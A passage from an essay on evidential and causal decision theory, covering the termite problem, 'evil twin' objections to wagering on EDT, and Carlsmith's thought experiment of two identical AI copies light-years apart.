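The main objection to paying is that the agent knows exactly what each act will bring her and chooses the smaller amount. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a principle of "guaranteed payoffs", which forbids this. Carlsmith doesn't find the objection decisive. He says everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, so part of the dispute is about what to call rational. He is more troubled by how much an agent should forget when she asks what she would have wanted to commit to. She could go back to before the toss, to her childhood, or to a time before she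 knew arithmetic.

Identification gives a partial answer. The agent keeps every world in which something chooses as she does and drops the rest, but she still needs prior odds for the worlds she keeps. If a digit of pi replaced the coin toss, it would be hard to say what those odds should be.

In a related problem, an agent saves money by treating more worlds as possible. She hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000. A reliable predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him 1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that she has no termites. David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory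 and the Ostrich*, agree, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent, and the agent counts the prediction as an instance. The predictor makes a prediction whether or not there are termites, so both possibilities keep their prior probabilities. Paying is then worth $-0.01 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.99 \cdot 1{,}000 = -10{,}990$, and refusing is worth −10,000. She therefore refuses, which is also what she would do under the best plan.

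### Evidence that breaks a correlation

So far each agent has made one choice with fixed evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents who act and observe repeatedly in an environment that contains them. A hidden state of the environment influences both what an agent sees and what she does, so each of her acts is evidence about that state. They find that EDT extends to this setting in two natural ways and CDT in one. The two versions of EDT differ in whether the agent treats only her next act or her whole future policy as evidence.

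Gathering information is also an act, and it can end the match between two choosers. An example comes from a dispute about how to act when unsure whether EDT or CDT is right. MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent in this position should give EDT extra weight in a large universe, because if EDT is right, her choice is evidence about what a great many similar agents do, so more is at stake. A critic replied that some of those agents might be "evil twins", who reason exactly as she does but have the opposite goals. Their success would count as a loss for her, so if she thinks they are as common as agents who share her goals, the extra stakes cancel.

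Suppose there are 100 such agents, and 60 have one set of goals while 40 have the opposite set. Each faces Newcomb's problem, and taking only the closed box gains 1 by the chooser's own standards. An agent who doesn't know which group she is in values one-boxing at $\tfrac12(60-40) + \tfrac12(40-60) = 0$. She might therefore investigate which group is larger.

But her evil twins investigate too, so everyone learns whether they are in the majority or the minority. The two groups now have different evidence, so a choice in one is no longer evidence about choices in the other. One-boxing is worth 60 to a member of the majority and 40 to a member of the minority, so everyone one-boxes. By the minority's standards, the result is −20. They would have done better if everyone had taken both boxes, but by the time they know they are the minority and want this, their choices are no longer evidence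 about the majority's.

Until the investigation, an evil twin passes the behavioural test, so the agent counts the twin as herself even though it works against everything she values. The critic concluded that, if the correlation starts out perfect, even slight evidence about the numbers leaves an agent correlated only with good twins.

Defenders of the wager don't accept that good and evil twins are equally likely. Evolution may favour broadly similar values, for example. One commenter expected evolved agents to mostly agree that happiness is better than suffering, though not on whether a room looks better in red or green. The critic also suggested that an agent's own existence is evidence that her kind is in the majority. The commenter answered that the form of updating that works with EDT supports almost no such inference. This is true of double halfing, which leaves the odds of the two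 hypotheses unchanged because the agent exists whether her group has 60 members or 40. A thirder would become 60 per cent confident that her group is the larger one.

### Copies light-years away

Carlsmith's main argument that choices can be evidence about distant copies uses two deterministic AI systems. Someone copies a system, moves the copy light-years away, and gives both exactly the same inputs. Each system can send the other a million or take a thousand for itself. If a system is 99 per cent confident that its copy will take the thousand, its expected payoff under CDT is 10,000 for sending the million and 11,000 for taking the thousand. But it will actually get a million if it sends the money and a thousand if it doesn't, and neither amount is close to those figures.

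Carlsmith illustrates the point by giving each system a whiteboard. Whatever one system writes on its own board also appears on the other, although no signal could travel between them in time. He calls this a kind of control without causation, and thinks much of it would remain if the systems differed slightly, such as if one had a blue hat and the other a red one.

Some readers objected to the word "control". One pointed out that two atoms with the same starting position and velocity move alike, but nobody says that either controls the other. Another said that an earlier state of the world causes both choices, so the system's choice is only correlated with its copy's. An evidential agent can accept both points, because EDT requires only the correlation. A more practical objection is that a copy with access to a source of randomness, such as dice, could break the match at once.

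It is also unclear how far the argument reaches beyond exact copies. A voter on an isolated island might vote because her vote is evidence that others like her are voting. Carlsmith asks whether a reader who hopes that the guards in a First World War prison camp were kind has some reason to be kinder herself. He doesn't know how strong such correlations are. He also cites the decision theorist Abram Demski's point that the more an agent's choice depends on unusual decision theory, the less evidence it gives about people who have never thought about the subject. Carlsmith advises against doing things that look foolish by ordinary standards, and he suspects that present attempts to influence distant civilisations this way would look misguided in hindsight.

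Oesterheld's sentence covers the two AI systems but not the voters or the guards, who are not perfectly correlated with the agent. EDT still treats her choice as evidence about theirs, so most of the choosers who matter to an evidential agent in a large universe fall short of the perfect correlation at which the proposal's advice changes abruptly. If each of the other choosers in the example with a thousand colours matches her with probability 99 per cent instead of 100, she identifies with nobody in a room of another colour, and the largest small-world cost at which she acts rises from 1,000 to about 980,000.
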